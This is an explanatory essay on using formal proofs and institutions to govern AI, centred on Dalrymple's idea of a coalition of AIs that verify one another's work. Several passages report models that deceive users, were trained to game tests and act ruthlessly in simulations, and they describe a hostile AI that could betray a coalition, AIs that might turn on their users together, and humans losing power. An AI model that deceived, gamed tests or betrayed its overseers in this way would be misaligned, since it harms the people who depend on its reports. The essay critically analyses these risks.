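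Some AI companies have begun to consult the public. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps, and proposes milestones for judging how democratic a company's decisions are. Such milestones would be useful because a consultation gives people little protection if the company can ignore the results.

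### Who accepts the proof

Ammann observes that a proof's value depends on the parties willing to act on it. Suppose a company tells a hospital that it has proved its drug pump can't deliver an overdose. The hospital has to decide whether the specification defines an overdose correctly, which its doctors can judge. It can run a small proof checker to confirm the proof. It also needs to know that the pump on the ward runs the program that the proof covers.

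One way to establish this is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The company publishes the fingerprint with its proof, and a secure chip in the pump signs a statement of which program the pump is running. If the program is secret, a zero-knowledge proof could show the hospital that a valid safety proof exists without revealing the code. One of ARIA's six teams is working on this sort of privacy.

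The proof then lets the hospital deal with a company it doesn't know without having to trust the company's good intentions. But the hospital still has to trust the chip's maker, and it needs a court or regulator to turn to if the maker lied. ARIA wanted its tools to be open so that many parties could check whether AI systems complied with internationally agreed rules, without relying on one government's word.

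### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple now wants AI systems to use such credentials with one another. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he says it is too late to prevent rogue AI, but he expects a great many AIs to have good values. These AIs could defend the world together if they had tools for proving things to each other. For example, they might build verified operating systems and check each other's work.

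He would like this coalition to have between 5 and 31 centres of power, because it would resemble a dictatorship with too few and struggle to change its own rules with too many. The range comes from a calculation he did several years ago and never wrote up. He is a leading advocate of proof, yet his idea is surprisingly similar to the view of Miller, who has long wanted many kinds of minds to hold one another in check.

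Part of Dalrymple's reason is that the diplomatic plan failed. In late 2025 Reuters reported that China had a crash programme to make its own advanced chips. He thinks the programme gave China's leaders enough reason to expect success that they would no longer agree to slow down, which in terms of the stag hunt means that $p$ had fallen too far.

He also became more optimistic about AI itself. He had questioned each new model to see whether models were becoming wise, and in 2025 some of their answers began to impress him. He cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated ways, and infers that good behaviour can spread in the same way. He also expects companies to avoid training that makes models deceptive, because such products don't sell. He now estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 5%, though in January 2026 he had put it at 5–8%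 and called that unacceptable.

This rests on Dalrymple's belief that some things really are good and that sufficiently reflective minds will tend to agree on what they are. His evidence for this is hard for anyone else to use. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, by Vals and davidad (the name Dalrymple writes under), lists "non-transferable" evidence from his own investigations of the models. A commenter called his theory "only a promissory note". He can't prove to other people that the members of the coalition he wants would be good, even though they could prove things to each other.

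Gabriel Alfour challenged him in davidad's *Dialogue*, also from January 2026. Alfour said that models regularly lied to him. He warned that anyone who talks to a model for hundreds of hours gradually adopts its way of judging things, and so becomes a worse judge of it. He also argued that most of what people know about goodness is in how they have built their societies, and that a model might discuss morality beautifully and still misuse power, as most people would. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive their users, and blamed training that rewards them for passing tests. He wouldn't trust them with critical systems unless they had to use formal verification.

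Dalrymple's argument for relying on many AIs has the same weakness as the auditors. He says that if each of 20 AIs has a one in 1,000 chance of turning against its users on a given day, a majority will never do so. That holds only if they act independently. If all 20 share a flaw that makes them turn together, the chance of a majority turning could be one in 1,000 a day, or about 31% over a year. Dalrymple wants a mixture of models partly for this reason, but he thinks that giving copies of one model different instructions would probably be enough. His own explanation of why Claude was ruthless in some business simulations suggests otherwise. He thinks its training taught it that tests are only games, and every copy would have learned a lesson like that.

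The coalition's proofs would also protect it from bad software more than from bad members. Members could prove that a piece of software was secure, but not that they themselves had good goals, because nobody can yet state a neural network's goals precisely enough for a proof. A hostile AI could also write correct proofs and build up an excellent reputation until betraying the coalition served its goals.

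When the interviewer asked how the coalition would form, Dalrymple admitted to "a bit of a gap" in his strategy. He expects it to form by chance, perhaps when a platform for AI agents earns money for the people whose agents join.

His plan wouldn't keep people in charge even if it worked. He thinks biological humans will inevitably lose their power over the next century, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad. He also sees a 20–30% chance of a somewhat dystopian concentration of power. Someone who mainly wants good values to shape the future might accept this, but people's freedom to run their own lives would depend on the coalition's goodwill.

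### When an institution writes a bad specification

Proofs seem to work best on narrow components, such as a payment rule or a drug pump, while institutions choose the specifications, notice gaps and repair damage. The DAO needed both, because trying to prove its payment rule correct would have exposed the mistake, and a recognised way to reverse a theft would have spared Ethereum five weeks of argument and a split.

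This arrangement fails if the wrong people control the institution. Beanstalk, a digital currency project on Ethereum, let its investors vote on what to do with its funds. In a single transaction on 17 April 2022, somebody borrowed about $1 billion, used it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed a proposal to hand over the funds, and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. A proof that no money could leave without a two-thirds vote would have remained true throughout, but it would not have prevented the theft, because the attacker had the votes.

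Proofs can make a captured institution more dangerous. If one drug company gained control of the board that signs sequences for DNA synthesis machines, the company could block the sequences needed for its rivals' medicines. Under an ordinary ban, a hospital could make a medicine anyway and defend itself in court, or an inspector could choose not to enforce the ban. Neither would be possible with a machine that provably makes only the sequences the board has signed.

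Requiring more people to approve a change has the same drawback as the veto points in the US Constitution. If $k$ of $n$ trustees must agree to change a specification, someone needs $k$ of them to impose a bad rule and

$$n - k + 1$$

of them to block a good one. The two numbers always add up to $n + 1$. With nine trustees and a threshold of five, either takes five people, but with a threshold of eight, any two can prevent a repair. Adding trustees improves both numbers, provided that the same pressure or bribe wouldn't sway them all.

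At the extreme, nobody can change the rules. Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum, hides where money came from by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let users prove that they made one of the deposits without showing which. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to alter its main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the unchangeable contracts weren't property that the Treasury could sanction, since nobody could own or control them. A service like this can protect a dissident whose government watches every payment, but it can also help a thief hide someone's stolen savings.

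Ammann asks whether institutions can adopt these technologies without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions roughly in line with human interests. The last such channel for Ethereum's dissenters in 2016 was to leave, which they could do because anyone can copy a blockchain. Patients who needed a medicine the board hadn't signed couldn't copy a DNA synthesis machine, and the law requiring the board's signature would presumably forbid them to build one.
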